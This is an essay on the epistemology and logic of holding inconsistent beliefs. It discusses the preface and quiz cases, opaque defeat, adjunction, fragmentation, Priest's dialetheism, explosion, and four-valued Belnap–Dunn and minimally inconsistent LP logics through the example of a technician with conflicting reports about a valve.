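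Only the liar could have given that answer. Both men would claim to be the truth-teller, so "no" misreports what the other man would say. Anita's evidence now implies that her friend was wrong, and her belief lost its justification as soon as she heard the reply. But even an expert logician needs some time to work this out. Until Anita has done so, for all she knows, the reply is as likely to confirm her belief as to refute it, and if she had to pick the truth-teller immediately, she should still point to the man on the right.

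Smith calls this opaque defeat, where the believer has a defeater but can't yet see that it is one. If she dropped the belief at once, she would be guessing, and Smith thinks that giving up a belief for a bad reason, like forming one for a bad reason, is open to criticism. For a while, keeping the belief is the best thing she can do. It is no longer justified, because her evidence now counts against it, but it is still rational. How long this lasts depends on how hard the reasoning is, how quickly she thinks and what else she has to attend to.

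In the quiz, unlike the puzzle, Anita sees immediately that her beliefs are inconsistent but can't see which of them have lost their justification. Dropping all her answers, or a random few, would almost certainly mean dropping some that are still justified. Even if she dropped exactly the right ones, it would only be by luck. So she may keep them all, although Smith says she does so only as a stop-gap while she finds out which to give up.

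### Whether justified and rational come apart

In *Knowledge and Prizes*, Littlejohn and Dutant do not distinguish rationality from justification. Smith quotes them as saying that they understand why some authors do, and that anyone who does should read the paper's claims as primarily about rationality.

Littlejohn and Dutant's own theory gives them little use for the distinction. They think a belief is worth having if it amounts to knowledge, and that it is bad both to believe something without knowing it and to fail to believe something one could know. A belief is rational if, given the believer's information, having it isn't likely to be worse than lacking it. In practice, it must be likely enough that the believer can know the claim. Her information therefore settles both whether the belief has enough support and whether it is her best option. Smith needs two standards for the quiz because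 he thinks some answers have lost their support but Anita should keep them anyway. On Littlejohn and Dutant's theory, the answers haven't lost their support, because each is still about 99% likely to be right and, if it is right, Anita probably knows it.

The puzzle of the two men is harder for Littlejohn and Dutant. Once the man on the right has replied, Anita's evidence makes it certain that he is the liar, so there is no chance that she knows he is the truth-teller. They seem committed to saying that her belief became irrational before she could have realised it. They could add that she has an excuse for the first few seconds. Smith would answer that this is his own distinction in different words, and he says that the distinction matters more than the terms.

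The disagreement about the quiz affects how Anita should regard her answers. On Smith's view, she should be somewhat dissatisfied with her beliefs and want to restore consistency. On Littlejohn and Dutant's, she can be at least as settled in each answer as she was before, because she has learned that ninety-nine of them are correct. Smith thinks this would be complacent. The argument about preferences doesn't decide between the two views, because Smith agrees that keeping the answers is better than abandoning them all and denies only that this makes every answer justified.

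Smith concedes that if Anita worked out that her answers were independent and equally well supported, she would have to give up all of them. This concession seems more damaging, though he thinks it hardly matters because she would almost certainly come across new evidence before she finished. But the recipient of Littlejohn's letters already seems to be nearly in that position, since the letters are independent and she trusts the writers equally. Smith's view then implies that, because one letter in a hundred is wrong, she should give up her belief about each of these relatives that he or she has died. He could reply that she can trust the writers equally without knowing that the letters provide exactly equal support. That is true of real letters, but it makes a great deal depend on differences too small for her to notice. Littlejohn and Dutant's view is more believable on this point.

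### Why a contradictory pair is different

Anita's answers don't contradict one another, and any 100 of her 101 beliefs could be true together. The technician who believes both the gauge and her colleague has only two beliefs, and each is the negation of the other. The size of an inconsistent set limits how probable all of its beliefs can be, because in any such set of *n* beliefs, at least one has a probability no higher than (*n* − 1)/*n*.

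1. The beliefs can't all be true, so in every possible case at least one of them is false.
2. The expected number of false beliefs, which is the average over all cases weighted by their probability, is therefore at least 1.
3. This expected number equals the sum of each belief's probability of being false, whether or not the beliefs are independent.
4. If every belief had a probability of being false below 1/*n*, the *n* probabilities would add up to less than 1, which line 2 rules out.
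5. So at least one belief has a probability of being false of 1/*n* or more, and a probability of being true of (*n* − 1)/*n* or less.

The result sets a ceiling on how probable all the members of an inconsistent set can be at once.

| Inconsistent set | Number of beliefs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is shut; the valve is not shut | 2 | 0.5 |
| The valve is shut; if it is shut, the pipe is dry; the pipe is wet | 3 | 0.67 |
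| A quiz with ten answers, exactly one of them wrong | 11 | 0.91 |
| Anita's quiz | 101 | 0.99 |

If belief requires a probability of at least 0.9, someone can rationally hold an inconsistent set of ten or more beliefs, but not a smaller one. No threshold above 0.5 would let her believe two contradictory claims. Littlejohn points out that a threshold of 0.5 or lower would allow this, and that most epistemologists think rationality requires any two beliefs to be consistent. His defence of inconsistency therefore doesn't extend to the technician. Each of her two beliefs, judged on its own as he recommends, is as likely to be false as true.

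Dutant and Littlejohn reach the same verdict about a quiz with two questions. Binh answers one about bears, and Charis answers one about cheetahs. They are equally well informed and equally confident, and then they learn that exactly one of them didn't know the answer. Both should then suspend judgment. The case of the gauge and the colleague is similar, except that the technician can work out for herself that one of them is wrong.

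Weighing true beliefs against false ones also separates the two cases. Believing both the gauge and the colleague beats suspending judgment only if an error is less bad than a true belief is good. With a true belief again worth *t* and a false one −*f*, keeping all the quiz answers yields 99*t* − *f*, which beats suspending judgment unless an error is at least 99 times as bad as a true belief is good. (This sum would also recommend believing of every lottery ticket that it lost. Dutant and Littlejohn avoid that result by counting only knowledge as worth having, since nobody knows that a ticket has lost before hearing the result.)

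Smith's defence of Anita needs a separate reply because it doesn't depend on her answers being probable. She may keep them because she can't tell which have lost their justification. The technician, however, knows exactly which two beliefs conflict and that she has no more reason to trust one source than the other. The conflict gives her a good reason to give up both beliefs.

Opaque defeat could still let her reasonably go on believing the gauge for a short time after her evidence stopped supporting it. Suppose her colleague had said only that the valve's handle was parallel to the pipe, and she needed a minute to remember that this means the valve is open. But she wouldn't believe that the valve was open until she remembered, and then she would also see the conflict.

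### The part played by adjunction

Anita can tolerate her inconsistent beliefs only if she doesn't have to combine them. If she joined her separate answers by repeated adjunction, she would form the single belief that all hundred are right. If she then added the quizmaster's statement that one is wrong, she would believe an explicit contradiction.

If the mistake is equally likely to be in any of the hundred answers, the probability that a given *k* of them are all right is 1 − *k*/100. It is 0.97 for three answers, 0.5 for fifty and 0 for all hundred. Each answer added to the conjunction by adjunction lowers the probability by 0.01. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson therefore treats adjunction as a "lossy" rule, unreliable in uncertain reasoning but still of some use.

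Kyburg rejected adjunction as a rule for what to accept, and Dutant and Littlejohn reject it as a rule for rational belief. Smith's theory keeps it for justified beliefs, because if two claims are each true in all the most normal situations, so is their conjunction. But he can't require it of merely rational beliefs, or Anita would have to believe a contradiction.

Jaśkowski gave up adjunction as a rule of logical consequence, but here classical logic can stay as it is. "*p* and *q*" still follows from *p* and *q*, but someone entitled to believe each separately isn't always entitled to believe the conjunction. The same restriction prevents explosion in Anita's case. Classically, her 101 beliefs imply that the moon is made of cheese, but only if she uses all of them as premises, and there is no chance that all of them are true. A conclusion she draws from just three of her answers is at least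 97% probable.

Some theories of knowledge make adjunction difficult to give up. The undated, anonymous manuscript *Rational Inconsistency Against Infallibilism* considers the view that a person knows something only if it has a probability of 1 on her evidence. Suppose that letters 1 to 99 are true and letter 100 is false. Littlejohn thinks the recipient can know what the 99 true letters report and also know that one letter is mistaken. If each of these things has a probability of 1, so does their conjunction, because adjunction adds no uncertainty when the premises are certain. The conjunction implies that letter 100 is the false one, so that also has a probability of 1. But she had no more reason to doubt letter 100 than any other letter, and Littlejohn says she may rationally go on believing it. Anyone who agrees with him about the letters should therefore accept that people can know things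 that aren't certain on their evidence.

If the technician rejects adjunction too, she can believe the valve is shut and believe it is not shut without having to believe it is both. That removes one objection to holding both beliefs, but it doesn't make either belief more probable than 0.5.

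## Whether anyone can believe a claim and its negation, and whether they ever should

A technician who rejects adjunction can keep "shut" and "open" as two separate beliefs, provided a person can have two such beliefs. Aristotle thought nobody could, because he treated opposite beliefs as contrary properties of a mind, and nothing can have contrary properties at the same time. Tarnowski (2020), in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, sides with the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, who objected that contradiction is a relation between statements and doesn't carry over to the states of believing them. "The valve is shut" and "the valve is not shut" can't both be true. But the negation of "she believes it is shut" is "she doesn't believe it is shut", not "she believes it is not shut".

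### What interpreters have to assume

The American philosophers W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett gave a more influential argument. We can't observe beliefs, so we ascribe them to people to make sense of what they say and do. In doing so, we assume that people mostly act in ways that would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. If the technician puts a bucket under a joint before unscrewing it, we infer that she thinks the valve is open. If we add that she also thinks it is shut, leaving the bucket in the cupboard would have made just as much sense. The two beliefs together fit whatever she does, so ascribing both to her doesn't explain her behaviour. If we interpret someone as believing an open contradiction, we have therefore probably misinterpreted her.

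Quine applied this to translation. If a linguist translates a sentence that speakers of an unfamiliar language accept as "*p* and not *p*", the linguist has more likely mistranslated their word for "not" than discovered people who accept contradictions. Davidson applied the same principle to people who share a language, and Dennett applied it to anything whose behaviour we can predict by treating it as a rational agent.

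The argument is right about many ordinary cases. Someone who answers "It is and it isn't" when asked whether it is raining usually means that it is drizzling. But such cases support only a presumption that people's beliefs are consistent. An interpreter who already knows that someone's beliefs are mostly consistent can recognise an exception. Suppose the technician writes "shut" in the log, assures her supervisor that the pipe is safe to open, and then warns an apprentice that water will come out of it. The log entry and the assurance are signs of one belief, and the warning is a sign that she also believes its negation.

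Tarnowski makes a similar point against Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so. Nobody can act as if a valve were both shut and not shut, so on her view nobody can believe it. Tarnowski replies that believing a negation takes more than failing to act on the original claim. He thinks it dogmatic to refuse to ascribe both beliefs to someone whose behaviour positively indicates each, when nothing indicates that she has rejected either. But behaviour won't often settle the matter. A technician who merely says "shut" and fetches a bucket may think the valve is probably shut and want to be careful.

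Davidson accepted that people have contradictory pairs of beliefs. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, discusses Davidson's example of Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has good reason to believe he will fail again. The thought is so painful that he also comes to believe he will pass. Davidson thinks the two beliefs are separated by a division in Carlos's mind, and that Carlos couldn't keep both if he were aware of them together. The logician Wilfrid Hodges likewise says that nobody can believe, "fully and without reservation", two things she knows to be inconsistent.

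### Inconsistent answers about whales

Direct evidence that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time is scarce. In 2012 Wood, Douglas and Sutton reported that people more inclined to think Princess Diana was murdered were also more inclined to think she had faked her death. Later work found that the correlation came almost entirely from people who rejected both theories.

In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo report two Princeton experiments with stricter requirements. The same person must give inconsistent answers without a chance to learn anything in between, the answers must express beliefs rather than guesses, and the person must acknowledge the inconsistency.

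In the first experiment, 500 adults in the United States each answered one of four sets of three questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Some participants saw the questions in that order, and others saw them in reverse, so that the facts about mammals were fresh in their minds when they reached the question about whether whales have hair. Participants could answer "I don't know", and Sommer and Lombrozo never counted those who did as inconsistent.

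In the first order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order. All participants then saw their three answers together and could change any they liked. Those who had been inconsistent were much more likely to change an answer. Of the 83 people who made a change, about 70% changed an answer that had caused an inconsistency.

Perhaps these participants had consistent beliefs and only changed how they read the questions from one to the next. The second experiment, with 274 people, tested this by adding sets of questions that are easy to read in different ways, for example "Do all ducks lay eggs?", "Do male ducks lay eggs?" and "Are male ducks ducks?" Someone who answers yes, no and yes may have taken the first question to be about species of duck. Each participant answered one ambiguous set and one factual set like the whale questions, then said whether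 any mistake was in their answers or in how they had read the questions.

| | Factual questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed their reading of the questions | 56% | 87% |

Only 8% of the participants, about 22 people, met all three requirements. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate.

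The whale questions reveal an inconsistent set of three beliefs, no two of which contradict each other. Someone who thinks that whales have no hair, that they are mammals and that all mammals have hair may never have put the last two together. If so, she doesn't yet believe that whales have hair, so she doesn't hold a contradictory pair of beliefs. The participants also tended to correct themselves once they saw their answers side by side, as Davidson and Hodges would expect. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people have inconsistent beliefs about dull subjects, but they don't show that anyone can knowingly keep a contradictory pair.

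### Beliefs kept in separate bodies

Sommer and Lombrozo think people compare only the beliefs that come to mind together. Nobody could compare all their beliefs, because a truth table for just 100 independent claims has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰. Several philosophers explain contradictory beliefs by what they call fragmentation. They think a person has several bodies of belief, each consistent, and consults different ones for different purposes. Seth Yalcin compares these bodies of belief to the maps in an atlas.

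David Lewis introduced the standard example, and Johnston describes a version by Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. Andy finds his way around London on foot and by train. On foot, he treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west. On the train, he believes the road runs north to south because a turn in the track misled him, and he gives directions accordingly. He has never compared the two beliefs. We can predict what he will do if we know how he is travelling, so the interpreter doesn't face the problem that ascribing contradictory beliefs to him would fit any behaviour.

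Lewis also wanted to keep classical logic without letting Andy's beliefs imply everything. If Andy reasons from only one body of belief at a time, his premises never contradict each other. The bodies work like the participants in Jaśkowski's discussive logic, except that they all belong to one person. Andy can believe each of two contradictory statements without believing their conjunction.

Robert Stalnaker has a further reason for separating the two beliefs. He represents a body of belief by the possible situations it leaves open. Believing that the valve is shut excludes every situation in which it is open, and believing that it is open excludes all the others, so a single body containing both beliefs would leave no situation open. Every claim would then count as believed. Putting the beliefs in separate bodies avoids this, because each body still leaves some situations open.

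Fragmentation also explains failures of memory that involve no inconsistency. In another example from Elga and Rayo, Jack can answer "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" but not "Who lives in apartment 2H?" There is no simple answer to whether he believes that she lives in 2H, because he can retrieve the information for one question but not the other.

The philosopher Aaron Norby objects that fragmentation only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. Unless the theory predicts which body of belief someone will consult, it amounts to saying that only active beliefs affect behaviour. Sommer and Lombrozo have a related doubt about their own results. All three whale questions are on one topic, so someone who sorted her beliefs by topic would keep the answers together and ought to notice the conflict. If each answer had its own body of belief, the division would explain nothing. Fragmentation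 explains Andy's case better, since his means of travel predicts which map he will use.

### Once she has noticed the conflict

Unlike Andy, the technician has the reading and the report in mind together and knows that they answer the same question. Lewis thought that someone who noticed such a conflict would fix it, and on Davidson's view becoming aware of both beliefs removes the division between them. Fragmentation therefore explains how she might have come to hold both beliefs, for example by reading the gauge in the morning and talking to her colleague at lunch without connecting the two, but it gives her no reason to keep both now that she sees the conflict.

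Johnston disagrees with Lewis and Davidson about what a person can do after noticing the contradiction. She considers a smoker who has resolved to quit after several failed attempts. His record supports the belief that he will smoke again, but Johnston thinks he can't seriously plan to stop unless he believes he won't. Suppose he is deciding whether to make an expensive bet that he can go a month without a cigarette. If he reasons only from the first belief, he ignores his control over his actions, and if he reasons only from the second, he ignores his record. Johnston concludes that he should believe both and weigh the reasons for each.

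However, he could take account of both sides without drawing either conclusion. His past failures are still evidence even if he hasn't made up his mind whether he will fail again. Johnston doubts that he could make decisions on that basis. This reply has some force for resolutions, because believing that he will succeed may help him succeed. That reason doesn't apply to a belief such as that a valve is shut, because holding the belief does nothing to shut the valve.

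Johnston contrasts the smoker with someone who finds two inconsistent figures in her tax records and can't carry on with both, because one is obviously a mistake and she needs the right number. The technician is in much the same position. Johnston defends keeping both beliefs where the considerations behind them are hard to compare, but the technician can compare her two sources directly, by how often each is right. One could argue that the colleague's report and the gauge reading belong to different ways of reasoning, since Johnston treats accepting testimony as a way of reasoning with its own rules, but the technician can still make that comparison.

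### Priest's five objections

Graham Priest, the dialetheist, thinks people ought to believe some contradictions, whereas everyone discussed so far has treated a contradiction as a sign of error. In "What's So Bad About Contradictions?", which Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb (2004) reprinted in *The Law of Non-Contradiction*, he answers five objections. His main example is the Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which he believes without reservation is both true and false. If he is sincere, and nothing suggests otherwise, then Davidson and Hodges are wrong about what a person can knowingly believe.

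If rational people believe whatever their beliefs entail, and a contradiction entails everything, then anyone who believes one contradiction should believe every statement. Priest first cites the preface as evidence that rational people needn't believe everything their beliefs entail. This helps less than it seems to, because the preface writer never joins her beliefs together, whereas someone who believes an explicit contradiction already has both halves in a single premise. Priest calls the preface reply a softening-up, and relies mainly on rejecting explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails everything. Classical logicians assume that no statement is both true and false, and without that assumption the inference fails. Quine complained that anyone who drops the assumption has changed the subject. Priest answers that people with rival theories can still be arguing about the same thing,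 as two physicists with different theories of motion are.

**Contradictions can't be true.** Priest finds four arguments for this and rejects them all.

- Some philosophers say that contradictions have no content. But we understand them well enough to disagree with them, and in classical logic they have too much content, since they imply everything.
- Others say that a statement means something only if it rules something out. "Everything is true" rules out nothing, yet we understand it and know that it is false.
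- A third argument defines "not *p*" as true exactly when *p* is not true. A true contradiction would then make *p* both true and not true, which is supposed to be impossible. That impossibility is what the argument was meant to prove.
- The last argument is that nobody ever observes a contradiction. Priest compares the principle that a whole is larger than any of its parts, which seemed certain until mathematicians took infinite collections seriously. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers. The Liar may likewise be an exception that people have wrongly set aside.

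He also offers a more everyday exception, the instant when he is walking out of a room and is exactly half in and half out. By symmetry, he is no more in than not in, so he must be both or neither. But if he is neither, he is both not in and not not in, which is also a contradiction. Many readers will prefer to say that "in the room" has no exact boundary. The Liar is the stronger case because the sentence contains nothing vague.

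Priest argues that believing a contradiction can be rational, because consistency is only one criterion among several for judging a theory. A flat-earther can make her view perfectly consistent by saying that light bends in space, or that the CIA faked the photographs taken there. Her view is still irrational, because she keeps inventing excuses for it. A good theory is also simple, solves problems and leads to new results, and these virtues can conflict with consistency and together outweigh it.

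Priest thinks this has happened with theories of truth. The simplest one consists only of statements like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", one for every sentence. Applying it to the Liar produces a contradiction, but the contradiction doesn't spread to other areas such as arithmetic. The consistent alternatives require complicated hierarchies and special exceptions, and Priest thinks none of them clearly solves the problem. The comparison may make his theory look better than it is, because its simplicity depends partly on a weaker logic, in which disjunctive syllogism is not generally valid.

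Priest considers an objection to this defence. If a contradiction is true, each half is both true and false, and surely one should reject what is false. Priest answers that truth trumps falsity. He argues that belief aims at truth, while calling a statement false only means that its negation is true, so one should accept a statement that is both.

One objection to accepting contradictions is that nobody could then be rationally criticised, because a person could answer any objection by accepting it along with her original view. Priest replies that accepting some contradictions doesn't commit anyone to accepting all of them, just as believing some things doesn't commit anyone to believing everything. A critic might say that if inconsistency isn't a decisive reason to reject a view, no weaker reason could be. But Priest denies that inconsistency is the strongest reason. He would sooner believe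 that the Liar sentence is both true and false than that he is a fried egg, although the second claim is consistent.

Priest does think that inconsistency counts against a view, because true contradictions are rare. He argues this from disjunctive syllogism, the rule that infers *q* from "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*". The rule leads from true premises to an untrue *q* only when *p* is both true and false. People use it constantly and seldom go wrong. Since plenty of statements aren't true, it must seldom fail because very few are both true and false. Someone who finds a contradiction in her views is therefore probably mistaken and should look for an alternative. Priest admits he has no general test for when she may stop looking.

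One objection to accepting both a claim and its negation is that nobody could then deny anything. If someone says "not *p*" but might also accept *p*, her listeners can't tell whether she rejects *p*. In reply, Priest distinguishes asserting a negation from denying a claim. To deny *p* is to express a refusal to accept it, which a person can do by her tone of voice or by thumping the table. Context normally shows which she means. People who think no contradictions are true need the distinction too, because someone who hasn't noticed that her beliefs are inconsistent may assert "not *p*" while still accepting *p*.

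### Explosion as a guide to inference

Priest answers the first objection by rejecting explosion. Sgaravatti argues in *Explosion and Reasoning* (2025) that explosion can be valid without giving anyone reason to believe everything.

He is responding to an argument against explosion. The argument starts from the principle that a person has some reason, which other evidence can defeat, to believe whatever follows from her beliefs. If explosion is valid, the technician who believes both sources has some reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese. She plainly has none, so explosion must be invalid.

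Sgaravatti doubts the principle because it implies that every belief gets some support just from being held, since every statement follows from itself. Few epistemologists accept that beliefs get such support, and some who do, such as Gilbert Harman, deny that reasons always extend to everything a belief implies.

Even if the principle is true, Sgaravatti thinks the extra reasons are useless, because they are defeated as soon as someone tries to use them. He calls such reasons inert. Suppose the technician tries to infer from "shut" and "not shut" that the plant is on fire. To make the inference competently, she has to respond to the form of the argument, and so be at least dimly aware of why it is valid. It is valid only because the premises can't both be true, which has nothing to do with fires. She could just as easily have inferred "the plant is not on fire" from the same premises. She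 can see that she might well have reached a falsehood, and this defeats her reason for the conclusion.

This explains, without a change of logic, why physicists didn't infer everything from Bohr's inconsistent model of the atom. Paraconsistent logicians may need the same explanation, because most of them allow classical reasoning about subjects they take to be consistent. If they are wrong about one of those subjects, their beliefs about it will imply everything, but they still shouldn't believe everything.

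Sgaravatti prefers to replace the principle with a weaker one, on which a person has some reason to believe whatever follows from any *consistent* part of her beliefs. On this principle, the technician has some reason to believe exactly what Rescher and Manor's logic allows from her belief base, which includes the claim that the pipe is dry but not the claim about the fire. Her reason to believe that the pipe is dry is defeated along with her reason to trust the gauge.

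The weaker principle has a gap. The mathematician Alan Turing raised a version of this problem with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had proposed that people draw no conclusions from a contradiction. Turing replied that they could still reach any conclusion without using the contradiction itself. Suppose the technician infers "the valve is shut or the plant is on fire" from "the valve is shut", and adds it to her beliefs. The new belief is consistent with "the valve is not shut", and together they imply that the plant is on fire. She can avoid this by applying the principle only to her original belief base. She believes the disjunction only because she trusts the gauge, so it can't support anything once she assumes that the gauge is wrong.

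### The Liar and the valve

If Sgaravatti is right, the technician can accept explosion and still have no reason to believe in the fire. That removes one objection to believing both sources, but neither it nor Priest's defence gives her a reason to do so. Priest accepts both halves of his contradiction, and their conjunction, because he thinks the Liar is both true and false. The technician thinks either the gauge or her colleague is wrong. As Tkaczyk puts it, people usually treat a contradiction as a challenge they have to deal with, whereas a dialetheist holds that the world itself is inconsistent, and not only our accounts of it.

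A mistake explains the conflict between the technician's sources far better than a valve that is both shut and not shut. Even reliable sources sometimes disagree because one of them is wrong, while Priest himself holds that true contradictions are rare and confined to unusual cases. He could say that a valve is both shut and not shut at the instant it closes, just as he is both in and not in the room when he is halfway through the door, but the technician's valve isn't moving.

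The evidence also works differently in the two cases. For Priest, the reasoning that shows the Liar to be true also shows it to be false, so evidence for one side needn't count against the other. With the valve, each report makes the other less likely to be right. To accept both reports under Priest's rule that truth trumps falsity, the technician would need sufficient evidence for "shut" and sufficient evidence for "open", and she doesn't have both.

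## Four-valued logic: recording that one has been told both

The technician shouldn't believe both the gauge and her colleague, but she can write down what each reported and reason from her notes. In 1977 the relevance logician Nuel Belnap designed a logic for a computer that does the same. The computer stores statements from several sources, each usually right, and answers questions from what it has stored. It never deletes anything, so sooner or later it will hold both a claim and its negation. Under classical logic, a single contradiction about a valve would then justify answering "yes" to every yes-or-no question, including unrelated ones about the payroll.

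### The four values

Belnap built on an idea of the American logician J. Michael Dunn, who let a statement have either of the two classical truth values, both of them or neither. Belnap's computer gives a simple statement, such as "the valve is shut", a mark *for* if at least one source has asserted it and a mark *against* if at least one source has denied it. That allows four values:

- told true: a mark for and none against
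- told false: a mark against and none for
- both: a mark for and a mark against
- neither: no marks

The marks of a compound statement depend only on the marks of its parts.

- "Not *p*" has a mark for if *p* has a mark against, and a mark against if *p* has a mark for.
- "*p* and *q*" has a mark for if both parts do, and a mark against if at least one part does.
- "*p* or *q*" has a mark for if at least one part does, and a mark against if both parts do.

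These are the classical rules, applied to each kind of mark separately. "Not" swaps told true and told false and leaves the other two values alone. The rule for "and" gives this table:

| and | told true | both | neither | told false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **told true** | told true | both | neither | told false |
| **both** | both | both | told false | told false |
| **neither** | neither | told false | neither | told false |
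| **told false** | told false | told false | told false | told false |

An argument is valid if every assignment of values that gives all the premises a mark for also gives the conclusion a mark for. A premise with the value both can therefore be used in reasoning. *Nothing but the Truth (2013)* calls this feature curious and explores the alternative, on which only the value told true counts. That alternative makes disjunctive syllogism valid, but it doesn't help the technician, because no assignment gives that value to both *s* and not *s*, so the two together would again imply everything.

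The resulting logic is called Belnap–Dunn logic or first-degree entailment. It keeps adjunction, simplification and addition. Ciucci and Dubois (2019), in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information*, generate it from fifteen rules of inference and no axioms. The logic can't have axioms because no statement has a "for" mark under every assignment. If nobody has mentioned a fire, even "the plant is on fire or it isn't" gets the value "neither".

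### What follows from the technician's belief base

The technician's base has five entries: *s* (the valve is shut), not *s*, *r* (the pump is running), "not *s* or *d*" (if the valve is shut, the pipe is dry) and "not *r* or *e*" (if the pump is running, the power is on). To see what follows from these entries, suppose that each has a mark for it.

Since *s* and not *s* both have a mark *for*, the value of *s* is *both*. The statement *r* also has a mark *for*, but not *r* needn't have one, so the base implies that the pump is running and doesn't imply that it isn't, whereas in classical logic it implied both. The statement about the fire doesn't follow either, because it can have any value.

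It also doesn't follow that the pipe is dry. The base has a mark for not *s*, which is enough to give it a mark for "not *s* or *d*", even if *d* is told false. Disjunctive syllogism fails here for a good reason, because the rule relies on *s* to rule out not *s*, and this base has marks for both.

The loss of *e* is harder to accept, because no source has denied that the pump is running. But *r* could still have the value both, which includes a mark for. Then not *r* would also have a mark for, so "not *r* or *e*" would have one whatever the value of *e*, and *e* could be told false. Four values for four simple statements allow 256 assignments. Of these, 24 give all five entries a mark for, and in some of the 24, *r* is both and *e* is told false.

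The entry *r* means only that some source has asserted *r*. The technician also knows that nobody has denied it, but she can't express this with "not", "and" and "or". (Logics with a consistency operator can express it.) The most she can infer is that either the power is on, or *r* and not *r* both hold. In other words, the power is on unless there is a conflict about the pump. She can infer the matching statement about the pipe, but she already knows there is a conflict about the pipe.

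Her conditionals are only disjunctions, but adding a stronger conditional would not solve her problem. *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, an entry in the TPTP library of problems for theorem-proving programs, describes the logic as having no conditional of its own and as "Not very useful!" Logicians can add one that lets her infer the second part whenever the first has a mark for it. She would then get *e*, but by the same step she would get *d* from the disputed *s*. She needs a way to treat the pump and the valve differently.

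### Assuming no more conflict than necessary

In 1979 Graham Priest proposed the Logic of Paradox, or LP, which has the same rules as Belnap's logic for "not", "and" and "or" but lacks the value "neither". Priest wanted it for sentences like the Liar, so his "both" means that a sentence really is both true and false, whereas Belnap's "both" describes what the sources have said. Ciucci and Dubois explain that, on Belnap's reading, LP suits sources that never leave a simple statement unanswered.

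Without the value neither, every logical truth of classical logic always has a mark for, including "the plant is on fire or it isn't" and "the valve is not both shut and not shut". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many paraconsistent logics keep the second law while rejecting explosion. In LP, that law has a mark for even when *s* is both, though it then also has a mark against.

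LP doesn't recover *e*. The assignment on which *r* is both and *e* is told false makes no use of neither, so LP allows it too. But that assignment supposes a conflict about the pump for which the technician has no evidence. In 1991 Priest proposed a version called minimally inconsistent LP, which disregards such assignments. To find what follows from a base in this logic:

1. List the LP assignments that give every entry a mark for.
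2. For each, note which simple statements have the value both.
3. Discard an assignment if another on the list has the value both for only some of the same statements and for no others.
4. Accept whatever has a mark for under all the assignments that remain.

The technician's base leaves 15 assignments at step 1. All of them give *s* the value both, and some give it to nothing else. Step 3 keeps only those, which leaves two. In each, *r* is told true, so "not *r*" has no mark for it, and "not *r* or *e*" can get its mark only from *e*. She can therefore infer that the power is on. The two assignments give *d* different values, so she still can't infer that the pipe is dry.

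| Does the base imply it? | Classical logic | Belnap–Dunn | LP | Minimally inconsistent LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is shut | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The valve is not shut | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The pump is running | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The pump is not running | yes | no | no | no |
| The pipe is dry | yes | no | no | no |
| The power is on | yes | no | no | yes |
| The plant is on fire | yes | no | no | no |
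| The plant is on fire or it isn't | yes | no | yes | yes |

The technician reaches the same conclusions about the pipe and the power in Batens's adaptive logics. If a base is consistent, step 3 leaves only assignments without conflicts, and minimally inconsistent LP gives exactly the classical conclusions. Arieli (1999), in *Multiple-Valued Logics for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, treats minimally inconsistent LP as one case of a general method of ranking the assignments that fit the premises and reasoning only from the preferred ones. The same ranking works if we restore the value neither, and *e* still follows.

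The drawback is that new information can cancel an old conclusion. If someone reports that the pump has stopped, *r* becomes both and *e* no longer follows. This never happens in Belnap's logic, because anything that follows from a base still follows from a larger one. But for a person deciding what to think, the cancellation is an advantage, because the new report is a defeater for her belief about the pump.

 

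Sometimes the evidence contains a conflict but doesn't settle which claim is in dispute. Suppose the base contains only the claims that the valve is shut, that the pipe is dry if the valve is shut, and that the pipe is wet. On one remaining assignment the conflict is about the valve, and on another it is about the pipe. If the technician adds that an alarm is off whenever the valve is shut, she still can't conclude that the alarm is off, because that conclusion fails on the assignment where the valve is in dispute.

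### Conflict joined with silence

The table for "and" gives told false when one statement is both and the other is neither, which looks like a mistake. Suppose the technician's sources disagree about whether the valve is shut and have never mentioned whether anyone inspected the boiler. "The valve is shut" is both and "someone inspected the boiler" is neither, so "the valve is shut and someone inspected the boiler" is told false, a value that doesn't record the conflict. Joining the same two statements with "or" gives told true.

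The marks explain the result. The colleague denies that the valve is shut, and so is committed to denying the conjunction. Nobody is committed to asserting it, since nobody has mentioned the boiler. Ciucci and Dubois reach the same answer in a different way. They treat each source as a consistent set of statements, draw its classical consequences, and call a statement "rejected" if at least one source implies its negation and none implies the statement itself. The conjunction is therefore rejected.

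So the value is defensible as a record of what the sources are committed to, but it is a bad guide to whether the conjunction is true. If plants like this one inspect their boilers 99% of the time, and the valve is as likely to be shut as open, the conjunction has a probability of about 0.5, hardly lower than that of *s* alone. A user who saw "told false" might think the question was settled, although that value depends entirely on the colleague's disputed report.

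Other results are harder to defend even as a record of what one has been told. Suppose the control panel shows that the valve is shut and the pipe is dry, while the colleague reports that the valve is open and the pipe is wet. "The valve is shut" and "the pipe is wet" each have the value both, and so does their conjunction. The conjunction therefore has a mark for it, even though each source's report implies that it is false. The thesis *Reasoning with Inconsistent Information* makes a similar point about adjunction. Belnap–Dunn logic allows one to combine the separate premises *p* and not *p* into the single statement "*p* and not *p*", but when one source supports *p* and another supports not *p*, people don't infer that the conjunction is true.

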